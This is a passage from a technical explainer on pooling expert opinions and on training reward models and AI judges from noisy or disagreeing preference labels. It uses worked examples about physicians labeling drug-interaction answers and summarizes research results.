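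The developer can also treat each opinion as a piece of evidence and add the log-odds. A contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 in favor of X, and B and C each contribute ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 in favor of Y:

2.944 − 0.847 − 0.847 = 1.250

This corresponds to a 78% chance that X is better, so A outweighs both colleagues.

That result depends on A's 95% being accurate. Suppose seeded questions show that A is right only 70% of the time when claiming 95%. A's log-odds contribution then falls to 0.847, which B's opinion cancels, and C's opinion leaves the pool favoring Y at 70%. For X to win, A must be right at least 84.5% of the time when claiming 95%. If the 70% estimate came from 14 correct answers to only 20 seeded questions at that confidence level, it couldn't rule out an accuracy that high.

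Adding log-odds also assumes even prior odds, meaning that X and Y were equally likely to be better before anyone judged them. If they weren't, each physician's probability already includes the prior, and adding three of them counts it three times. The correction for k experts is

pooled log-odds = sum of the experts' log-odds − (k − 1) × prior log-odds

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both report 25%. If the prior was 50%, both found evidence against the claim and the pooled probability is 10%, but if the prior was 10%, both found evidence for it and the pooled probability is 50%. In the example of the three physicians, suppose everyone knew that warnings are right in two thirds of such cases. If A is taken at face value, the pooled probability of X then drops from 78% to 47%.

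The other assumption is independence, meaning that once we know which answer is better, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates why this matters with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should put the probability that the coin has two heads at two thirds. If two people report two thirds after seeing the same flip, the pooled probability is still two thirds. If they saw different flips of the same coin, it is four fifths. The reports are identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which pooled probability is right.

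B and C might have the same problem. If both simply looked up the drugs in Lexicomp, their opinions are one piece of evidence. The table shows how much this matters:

| Rule | A's 95% taken at face value | A's 95% counted as 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Y | Y |
| Most confident physician | X | Three-way tie |
| Average of the probabilities | X, 52% | Y, 57% |
| Sum of the log-odds | X, 78% | Y, 70% |
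| Sum of the log-odds, B and C sharing one source | X, 89% | Even, 50% |

### What a majority vote is worth

If all experts are equally accurate, their votes carry equal log-odds, so adding the log-odds amounts to counting votes. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a majority vote makes the fewest possible errors when the voters are independent, equally accurate, right more than half the time, and choosing between two options that were equally likely beforehand.

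In the earlier panel of three such physicians, each right 75% of the time, the majority was right 84% of the time. That is the sum of a 42% chance that all three are right (0.75³) and a 42% chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). With nine physicians, the majority is right 95% of the time.

The 84% is an average over unanimous and split votes. When all three experts agree, the odds that they are right are 27 to 1, or 96%. When they split two to one, two opposing votes cancel and the remaining one has a 75% chance of being right. A developer who knows how the experts voted should use these figures instead of 84%.

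If the developer knows only that X won the vote, 84% is a fair estimate of the chance that X is correct. It overstates how many physicians would agree. When the majority is right, 75% of physicians share its view, and when it is wrong, only 25% do. The chance that another physician would agree with the majority is therefore

0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.67

A soft label of 0.84 would be well calibrated as the probability that the preferred answer is correct, but overconfident as a prediction of a colleague's choice. The gap widens as more experts are added. Going from three physicians to nine raises the log-odds of a correct majority from 1.69 to 2.97, though no physician has become surer or more accurate. Where experts disagree over values, the share of them who prefer each answer may be the only meaningful number.

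Majority voting also amplifies errors on misleading items. If each physician has only a 40% chance of being right about a drug interaction, the majority will be right 35% of the time with three physicians and 27% of the time with nine.

### Weighting experts by their record

If experts differ in accuracy, the best weight for an independent expert who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets zero. This rule uses each expert's average accuracy and ignores how sure they are about a particular item. If expert A is right 90% of the time and chooses X, while experts B and C are each right 70% of the time and choose Y, the rule selects X, which has a 62% probability of being correct.

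A single accuracy figure for each expert can hide a bias toward one answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate a separate error rate for each possible true answer. Suppose A is a cautious physician who picks the warning on 95% of the pairs where the warning is better, but also on 60% of the pairs where the reassurance is better. A's vote for the warning then multiplies the odds that the warning is better by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If B and C both pick the reassurance, and each is right 70% of the time in both kinds of cases, the reassurance is better with a probability of 77%. When A picks the reassurance, that vote multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

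The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A typical version starts by treating the majority's choice on each item as a provisional answer. It estimates every expert's error rates from these answers, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the original procedure often estimates an error rate of exactly zero. That is implausible for any physician, and it would let a single vote overrule all the others. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time, which carries roughly the weight of eight observed ratings.

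In simulations of product labeling, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the Dawid-Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed one class more often than they wrongly reported it. The simpler method of weighting each person's vote by a single reliability score barely improved on majority voting. But the simulated annotators voted independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes.

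Real experts may share mistakes. If B and C agree on every pair because both rely on Lexicomp, the method can rate them as nearly perfect and A as careless. It measures accuracy by consistency with a pattern in the votes, so it cannot detect a mistake that most of the experts share. Preference data adds another difficulty, because "the first answer is better" can mean something different for each pair. To measure a bias like A's, the developer would first have to recode each pair, for example by which answer is more cautious.

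Seeded questions let the developer check each expert without relying on the others. Roger Cooke's classical model, a 1991 method from risk analysis, uses them to measure calibration. Experts give ranges for a set of quantities, some of which the organizer already knows. Each expert gets a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The final estimate is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

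Suppose each physician gives 90% ranges for 20 seeded quantities, such as how much one drug raises the blood level of another. B's ranges contain the true value 18 times, C's 16 times and A's 12 times. In a simplified version with one range per quantity, their calibration scores are 1, 0.18 and 0.0004. Narrower ranges can't make up for a difference that large, so A's opinion about the pair gets almost no weight, and the average of B and C favors Y at 70%.

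Recalibrating A's confidence also gave 70% for Y, but it kept A's opinion as evidence for X, which B and C together outweighed. The classical model gives A no weight and averages B and C, without counting their agreement as additional evidence. Adding the log-odds of B and C alone would give 84% for Y. The classical model is safer if B and C share a source, but it wastes information if they don't. Its score also penalizes misses heavily when there are few questions, since C lost most of the possible weight for just two more misses than expected. Good calibration about quantities also might not carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers.

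### Shared mistakes

In their review *Making better decisions in groups*, Bang and Frith (2017) explain that people with similar training and sources will reach similar conclusions even when they work separately. So keeping annotators apart prevents copying but doesn't make their errors independent.

A common formula converts n experts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

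effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are worth 5/2.6, or about two, independent experts. A hundred such experts would be worth less than 2.5, so adding more of the same kind soon helps very little.

The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes, and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. If five physicians are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 90% of the time. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) puts the figure at about 79% for a correlation of 0.4. But if the correlation arises because all five copy the same source on 40% of pairs and judge the rest independently, and the source is also right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time.

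Shared mistakes reduce the reliability of unanimous votes most of all. If their errors are independent, five physicians who agree are right 99.6% of the time. In the example with copying, they are right only 81% of the time, because most unanimous votes come from the shared source.

Recent measurements of such correlations come mostly from AI judges. On 1,133 preference pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten language models, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels and found a correlation of 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. That panel still outperformed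 every individual judge, but the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Physicians' errors could be more or less correlated than those of language models.

A developer can reduce the correlation by choosing experts who trained in different places or use different references. Bang and Frith describe another approach, in which each expert predicts what share of colleagues will agree with them, and the developer favors the answer that proves more popular than predicted. Suppose A checked Micromedex, knows that few colleagues do, and expects 20% of physicians to choose the warning, while B and C expect 10%. The average prediction is 13%, but one of the three physicians (33%) chose the warning, so this rule gives X. Bang and Frith report that the procedure can do better than both majority voting and weighting by confidence. However,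 measuring popularity reliably takes more than three experts, and the procedure helps only if the better-informed experts know that they are in the minority.

### Tests on doctors

The most direct comparison between voting and following the most confident doctor comes from general practice. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed two experiments. In one, 260 doctors diagnosed nine written cases, and in the other, 30 doctors examined 12 actors playing patients. For some diagnoses, the doctors used software that suggested possible diseases. The researchers simulated groups of three to nine doctors and combined the independent diagnoses within each group.

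Choosing the most common diagnosis beat the average doctor in both experiments, with and without the software, and larger groups did better. Choosing the most confident doctor's diagnosis gave small gains on the written cases and none with the actors, and it never beat choosing the most common diagnosis. Choosing the most senior doctor's diagnosis generally reduced accuracy.

Confidence predicted accuracy only in the written cases, where each additional point on an eight-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.23 (a coefficient of 0.21). With the actors, the coefficient was −0.01, but this second experiment was small, and its 95% interval of −0.24 to 0.21 doesn't rule out a similar relationship. Doctors may also have used the scales differently from one another, in which case the highest rating in a group could come from the boldest doctor rather than the one with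 the best evidence.

Voting improved accuracy on eight of the nine written cases but reduced it on five of the 12 cases performed by actors. Without the software, individual doctors were right 63% of the time on the written cases and 48% of the time on the acted ones. Voting tended to fail on the harder cases, especially when many doctors made the same mistake. Experts are also likely to be most overconfident on these cases.

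Mammography is closer to preference labeling because the radiologist chooses between two options, recalling the patient for more tests or not. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76% of the patients with cancer and 34% of those without it. Depending on how many votes a recall required, groups of five could either recall 86% of the patients with cancer with about the same rate of false alarms, or reduce false alarms to 23% while finding about as many cancers as a single radiologist.

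These groups outperformed their best individual member, but not by as much as independent readers would have. If five readers with the average error rates made independent mistakes, a majority vote would find 91% of the cancers with only 21% false alarms. The real groups had to give up much of the improvement in detection to reduce false alarms, or vice versa. Some mammograms probably mislead most radiologists, so their errors are correlated.

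Wolf and colleagues also weighted each radiologist by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the radiologist's accuracy. They measured accuracy on half of the mammograms and tested the rule on the other half. The weighted rule did slightly better than equal weights. Most of the benefit came from having several readers, and the benefit leveled off at about nine. The adjustable threshold is also useful for annotation, since a developer might decide that two out of five physicians are enough to reject an answer as dangerous.

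The gains can be larger when there are many possible answers. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students rank possible diagnoses. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, groups of two 75%, and groups of nine 85.6%. On cases in a specialist's own field, the specialist was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for two nonspecialists together.

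These figures count an answer as right if the correct diagnosis is among the top three, which is easier than choosing the one correct label. When only the group's first choice counted, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time. That figure fell to 62.3% when the researchers ignored the order in which each person had ranked the diagnoses. So each person's ranking contained useful information, even though comparing confidence between people is unreliable.

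Selecting confident answers is less useful once a group is large enough. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, individual nonexperts were right 58.6% of the time, and 61.4% of the time when highly confident. Groups of eight nonexperts were right 68.5% of the time using all answers and 68.4% using only highly confident ones, about as often as a single expert (68.4%).

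Combining human and AI judgments can reduce shared errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 physician diagnoses on 2,133 cases with the answers of five language models. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, yet adding one physician's diagnosis improved every model's results. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, particularly when they were wrong.

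The models in that study, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. The best of them gained the least from a physician's help, so the benefit may be smaller with current models. The principle still applies to a panel of annotators, where a less accurate member can help if they make different mistakes from the rest.

### When an average is too cautious

An average of overconfident forecasts can itself be underconfident. Suppose five physicians are each 95% sure of their choices and right 75% of the time, so each is overconfident by 20 points. The table compares the average of their probabilities with the chance that the majority is right, first with independent errors and then with the copying described earlier:

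| Vote | Average forecast | Majority right: independent | Majority right: copying on 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 to 1 | 77% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 to 0 | 95% | 99.6% | 81% |

When the experts' errors are independent, the average is too low in every row. Each dissenting vote lowers the average, but agreement can't raise it above the individuals' own confidence. The average is also too low for well-calibrated forecasters with separate evidence. If five of them all say 60% and the prior odds were even, the average is 60%, but adding the log-odds gives 88%.

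*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two reasons why the average of several forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. Random errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to go toward the middle than toward the end of the scale, so they pull the average toward 50%. Forecasters also stay closer to 50% because they know they haven't seen all the evidence, although the group as a whole has seen more of it. Taking the median avoids the first problem but not the second.

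The usual remedy is to push the average outward, which forecasters call extremizing. One way is to raise the odds to a power d:

new odds = (average forecast's odds)^d

With d = 2, an average of 77% becomes 92%, which is closer to the 96% in the table. A d of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and a d below 1 moves it toward 50%.

But in the last row, where the physicians copy a shared source, they all say 95%, which is already too high, and pushing the average outward makes it worse. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show mathematically that shared information reduces the right amount of extremizing and can even make it correct to pull the average inward. They also measure extremeness from the base rate instead of from 50%. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast,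 so pushing it outward means raising it.

Individual overconfidence and an overcautious average therefore need separate corrections. The developer can first reduce each expert's stated confidence to match their record, then combine the results, and finally use seeded questions to decide how much more or less extreme to make the combined forecast. The experts must all answer the same seeded questions for the last step. If each gets different ones, the developer learns how often each expert is wrong but not whether they are wrong on the same questions.

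## How can reward models be trained to respect uncertain labels?

Developers can train a reward model on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's choice, have it predict how much people will disagree, or give less weight to labels that look unreliable. These methods help with scattered errors, and some help find the pairs annotators disagree on. But none of them would catch an expert who is confidently and consistently wrong if nobody contradicts them, and methods that judge reliability by agreement can make the damage worse. The experiments behind these methods tested ways of training a model on labels, but none measured whether the annotators were well calibrated.

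### Certainty the annotators never had

Reducing several votes to one majority label can make a reward model more confident than the annotators were. Suppose 75% of physicians prefer answer B on a type of question. If the developer trains on every vote, the reward model learns a 75% preference, which is a reward gap of 1.10 between the answers. If the developer instead keeps only the majority choice from panels of five physicians, B wins in 90% of panels and the gap rises to 2.16. The larger gap is justified if B is correct and the dissenters made independent mistakes, but not if they wanted a shorter answer.

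In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined how often annotators disagreed and why. They counted a pair of answers as divided if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then sorted divided pairs by cause, with some pairs having more than one. Length was the most common cause, a factor in 38% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was a factor in 20% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. Errors in an answer, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor, were a factor in only 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgment,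 since three of the researchers reached a kappa of just under 0.6 when they classified the same pairs.

Most of this disagreement therefore isn't evidence of overconfidence about facts. But a reward model that learns a near-certain preference for the longer answer still overestimates how likely people are to prefer it.

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's labels and others on all the individual labels, then tested them on 500 new pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Using all the labels made the Bradley-Terry models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average probability that the model gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. The drops on HelpSteer2 were smaller, from 75% to 72% on the first kind of pair and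 from 67% to 63% on the second.

However, neither kind of training led the models to reflect annotator disagreement reliably. A useful model would usually give a smaller reward gap to a pair on which annotators strongly disagreed than to other pairs, and chance alone would produce this result 50% of the time. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels did so 46% of the time and the model trained on all labels 44%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 48% and 49%.

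These figures may make the models look slightly worse than they are if the comparison included agreed ties, which should also have small gaps. One model was trained on the combined scores of each answer's annotators to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 1.34 on strongly divided pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties, so its scores for divided pairs were closer to those for agreed preferences than to those for ties. An AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested did no better, naming a winner in 74% of divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

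### Smoothing and flipping labels

One of the simplest remedies is label smoothing, which treats every hard label as slightly uncertain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied it to reward models with this loss:

loss(d) = −(1 − α) ln σ(d) − α ln σ(−d)

Here d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If α is 0.1, each hard label becomes a soft label of 0.9, and the loss is lowest when d is 2.20 instead of continuing to fall as d grows. The researchers found smoothing especially useful on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, where ordinary training quickly drove the loss to zero and the model learned superficial patterns.

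Smoothing with a single α for all pairs treats every label as equally likely to be wrong. This limits the damage from a confident mistake but doesn't identify the mistake. With an α of 0.1, the reward model learns a 90% preference for the wrong answer rather than one close to 100%. If several physicians label each pair, smoothing can also count doubt twice, because their split votes already reflect it. When 75% vote for B, the same α lowers the average label from 0.75 to 0.70 and the reward gap from 1.10 to 0.85.

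Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried to find the wrong labels. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The models differed only in the order of their training data. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models gave the rejected answer a higher reward on average, even though they had been trained on those labels.

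The researchers checked whether such labels were wrong by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gaps, 54% of pairs with gaps close to zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps. Reversing the most suspect labels in the training data improved the reward model. In GPT-4's evaluation, chatbots trained with the corrected reward models also gave better responses to harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests.

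This works when wrong labels are scattered among correct ones, because the ten models can then learn the correct pattern and identify the exceptions. If most of the physicians who label drug interactions make the same mistake, all ten models would learn it, because they train on the same labels. The developer would then reverse the labels of the few physicians who got the interaction right. The researchers recommend flipping and smoothing labels only if the developer can accurately identify the noisy ones.

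### Predicting a spread of opinions

A Bradley-Terry model gives two answers the same reward both when everyone thinks they are equally good and when half of the annotators love one and half love the other. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The difference between two answers' rewards then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

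variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie, and the model uses ρ only in training. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the predicted probabilities of these labels and the annotators' votes.

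If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts that 20% will call the pair a tie, 23% will strongly prefer A, and 23% will strongly prefer B.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model to predict the probability of each score, from one to five, that annotators could give an answer. The table shows how often each model's choices matched the annotators' and its AUROC for finding strongly divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that a strongly divided pair gets a higher "divided" score than a pair that isn't strongly divided, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

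| Reward model | MultiPref: agreement | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: agreement | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, older training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, KL training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

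The best AUROC was about 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry models' on both datasets. However, that baseline was low, and an AUROC of 0.615 still puts the pairs in the wrong order 38% of the time. The test was also small, since 500 pairs would include only about 55 strongly divided ones from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2.

A developer could still use such a model to decide which questions need a second expert. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test of chatbots on real users' requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and another eight were ambiguous.

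Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that plain A-or-B choices can't determine the spread. Doubling every average reward and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. Zhang and colleagues set the scale with fixed cutoffs for slight and strong preferences, which assumes that all annotators mean the same thing by those words.

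Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place an answer above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, its average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The researchers report better reward models and better chatbots on four datasets. However, they derived the labels from the scores of other reward models or judges rather than collecting them from new annotators, so those scorers' mistakes can carry over into the result.

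Reward models that predict a spread treat disagreement as information, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that most disagreement comes from taste. If a confidently wrong physician labels the same pairs as physicians who know better, the predicted spread will be wide, and the developer can investigate. But if everyone who labels drug interactions makes the same mistake, the spread will be narrow, and the reward model will look trustworthy on those questions even though it is wrong.

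### AI judges that report probabilities

Some developers replace the reward model with an AI judge that reads both answers and writes its verdict. *Judging with Confidence* trained such judges to state the probability that a randomly chosen member of a population would prefer answer B. Where ten labels were available per pair, the judge learned to write the share that chose B. Where there was only one, reinforcement learning rewarded the judge's stated probability p with a version of the Brier score:

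reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier payment example, the judge does best on average by giving the true probability. Rewarding it only for picking the right side would push it toward certainty, as in the example of a model that assesses its own answers.

The table compares three ways of getting probabilities from two small open models. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's probability and the share of ten votes. Temperature scaling divides all of a judge's log-odds by one number, chosen to fit a separate set of labels.

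| Judge | Typical error (points) | Calibration error (points) | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, prompted to reason | 33 | 8.7 | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 29 | 8.3 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier training | 28 | 8.8 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompted to reason | 40 | 16.9 | 72.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 34 | 15.3 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier training | 30 | 10.2 | 85.8% |

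Brier training clearly helped Qwen. For Gemma, it improved agreement with the majority, but temperature scaling gave nearly the same typical error and slightly better calibration. Temperature scaling takes much less compute, and a developer could apply it to a reward model too. But neither temperature scaling nor raising the penalty β can correct overconfidence that differs between subjects.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, simulated the population in these experiments by supplying the training labels while playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned to match one model's simulation of how people differ. The researchers also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs, each labeled by three people. The Brier-trained Gemma matched the majority's choice 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

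A judge of this kind learns to predict what its labelers would say, including their mistakes. If 95% of physicians wrongly prefer the reassuring answer about a drug interaction, a perfectly trained judge will give that answer a probability of 95%. Only questions with known answers can expose such mistakes. On JudgeBench, the Brier-trained Gemma scored 46.6%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 44.6%, under a strict standard that required judging each pair in both orders. But the comparison doesn't include Gemma before this training, so we can't tell whether matching a population's opinions made it better or worse at recognizing correct answers.

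### Learning whom to trust

Other methods try to work out which annotators are reliable while the chatbot trains. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each pair has an error-free preference and that each annotator reports it correctly with some probability η. If the model currently gives the annotator's choice a probability p, the chance that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

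Training then uses w as a soft label. The annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels, and the two steps repeat. At the start, p is close to 50%, so w is close to η and the method works like label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for each annotator. Later, the model's predictions affect w more.

Suppose physician A prefers an answer that warns against combining two drugs to one that is reassuring. A's estimated reliability is 80%, but the model has learned from other physicians to give the warning only a 10% chance of being the better answer. Then w is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A's label for the warning becomes a soft label favoring the reassuring answer, and A's estimated reliability falls. This corrects the label if A misclicked, but it is a mistake if A is the only physician who checked the evidence.

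The method can also add certainty. If every physician has an estimated reliability of 80% and 75% of them choose B, the best-fitting p solves

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.75

which gives p = 92%. The model puts most of the dissent down to error. If the dissenting physicians had different values or preferred a different style, the true preference was 75% and the model is now overconfident.

Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers each annotator's true reliability, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences perfectly. An overconfident model doesn't meet that condition. In practice, the method usually improved the results of four existing training algorithms, by up to seven percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. This is evidence that the method helps with ordinary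 noise, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the chatbot has learned an expert's mistake.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine several labels for each pair before training. Their method, RGPO, uses the Dawid-Skene procedure to estimate each annotator's reliability and the most likely label, which can be a tie. It drops the ties and trains with DPO on the rest, multiplying each pair's loss by a weight:

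s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

weight = ½ (1 + tanh(s/λ))

P is one answer's share of the votes, with each vote counted in proportion to the annotator's reliability. The agreement score s is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. With λ = 1, an even split gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

On MultiPref, this method raised a small Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%. Removing the weights lowered the win rate to 45.4%, while keeping the weights but removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, below ordinary DPO. So most of the gain came from choosing better labels, perhaps because the share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Discarding pairs that annotators had marked as low-confidence gave 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain. Results were less consistent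 with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose Arena-Hard score with DPO fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

### When agreement rewards a shared mistake

Suppose physicians A, B and C label 100 pairs about drug interactions, with no ties. A studies the evidence for each pair and is right 90% of the time. B and C look up every interaction in the same database, so they always give the same label, and they are right 70% of the time. A's errors are independent of the database's.

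The majority always sides with B and C. An estimate based on agreement therefore rates them as 100% reliable and A as only 66% reliable, because A agrees with them on 66 pairs. Repeating the procedure changes nothing, since the labels it infers already match B's and C's perfectly. RGPO would then produce these training data:

| Pairs | Number | Labels that are correct | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
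| All three agree | 66 | 63 | 0.88 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 34 | 7 | 0.59 |

A is right on 27 of the 34 disputed pairs, but the training data always contain the answer B and C chose. These pairs would have had a weight of 0.54 if the method had treated the three physicians as equally reliable, so estimating reliability slightly increases the influence of the mistakes B and C share. The lower weight for disputed pairs limits the harm, but it applies equally to the seven pairs that B and C got right.

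If seeded questions showed that A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 70% of the time, then with votes weighted by log-odds, A's vote would outweigh B's and C's combined, even if the developer didn't know that B and C share a source. Then 90 of the 100 labels would be correct instead of 70.

This problem can arise even if none of the three physicians is overconfident, but overconfidence makes it more likely if it stops B and C from checking other sources.

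### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Most preference datasets have only one label per item, so a developer can't compare annotators directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with those of similar answers instead. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains on single answers labeled good or bad. It first converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers z that represents its meaning. The cost of matching the label r of one answer to the model's prediction r̂ for another is

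cost = (distance between their z's)² + loss(r, r̂)

The method matches labels to the reward model's predictions, favoring matches where the two answers are similar and the label fits the prediction. Finding the best overall matching is a problem known as optimal transport. The method only has to match a fraction κ of the data, so it leaves out the labels that fit worst. The reward model trains on the matched labels and makes new predictions, and the process repeats.

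To test this, the researchers flipped some labels in three public datasets and measured each reward model's error on the labels they had left unchanged. On HelpSteer, NVIDIA's original dataset of rated answers, the average squared error fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 with their method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content, it fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The best rival method achieved much of the same improvement, with errors of 0.066 and 0.062.

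The developer has to choose κ. The best value was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, but that share is hard to know. The researchers used software to flag suspect labels in public datasets, and it flagged 4% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. If much of the conflict in the last two is about taste, a developer who trusted these estimates would discard a lot of honest disagreement.

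Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, so it could fail when noise imitates a systematic pattern. They mention deliberate attacks, but an honest expert with a firm false belief could produce the same pattern. Suppose 80 of 100 labels on similar drug questions reflect the same mistake and 20 are correct. With κ at 0.8, the lowest-loss solution may be to leave out the 20 correct labels. A careless annotator's random errors would do less damage than a mistake that a careful annotator makes every time.

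### What each method needs

The methods require developers to collect different data. The last row of the table describes the correction from earlier sections, which replaces an expert's stated confidence with their measured accuracy on seeded questions.

| Method | Several labels per pair | Annotator identities | Answer key |
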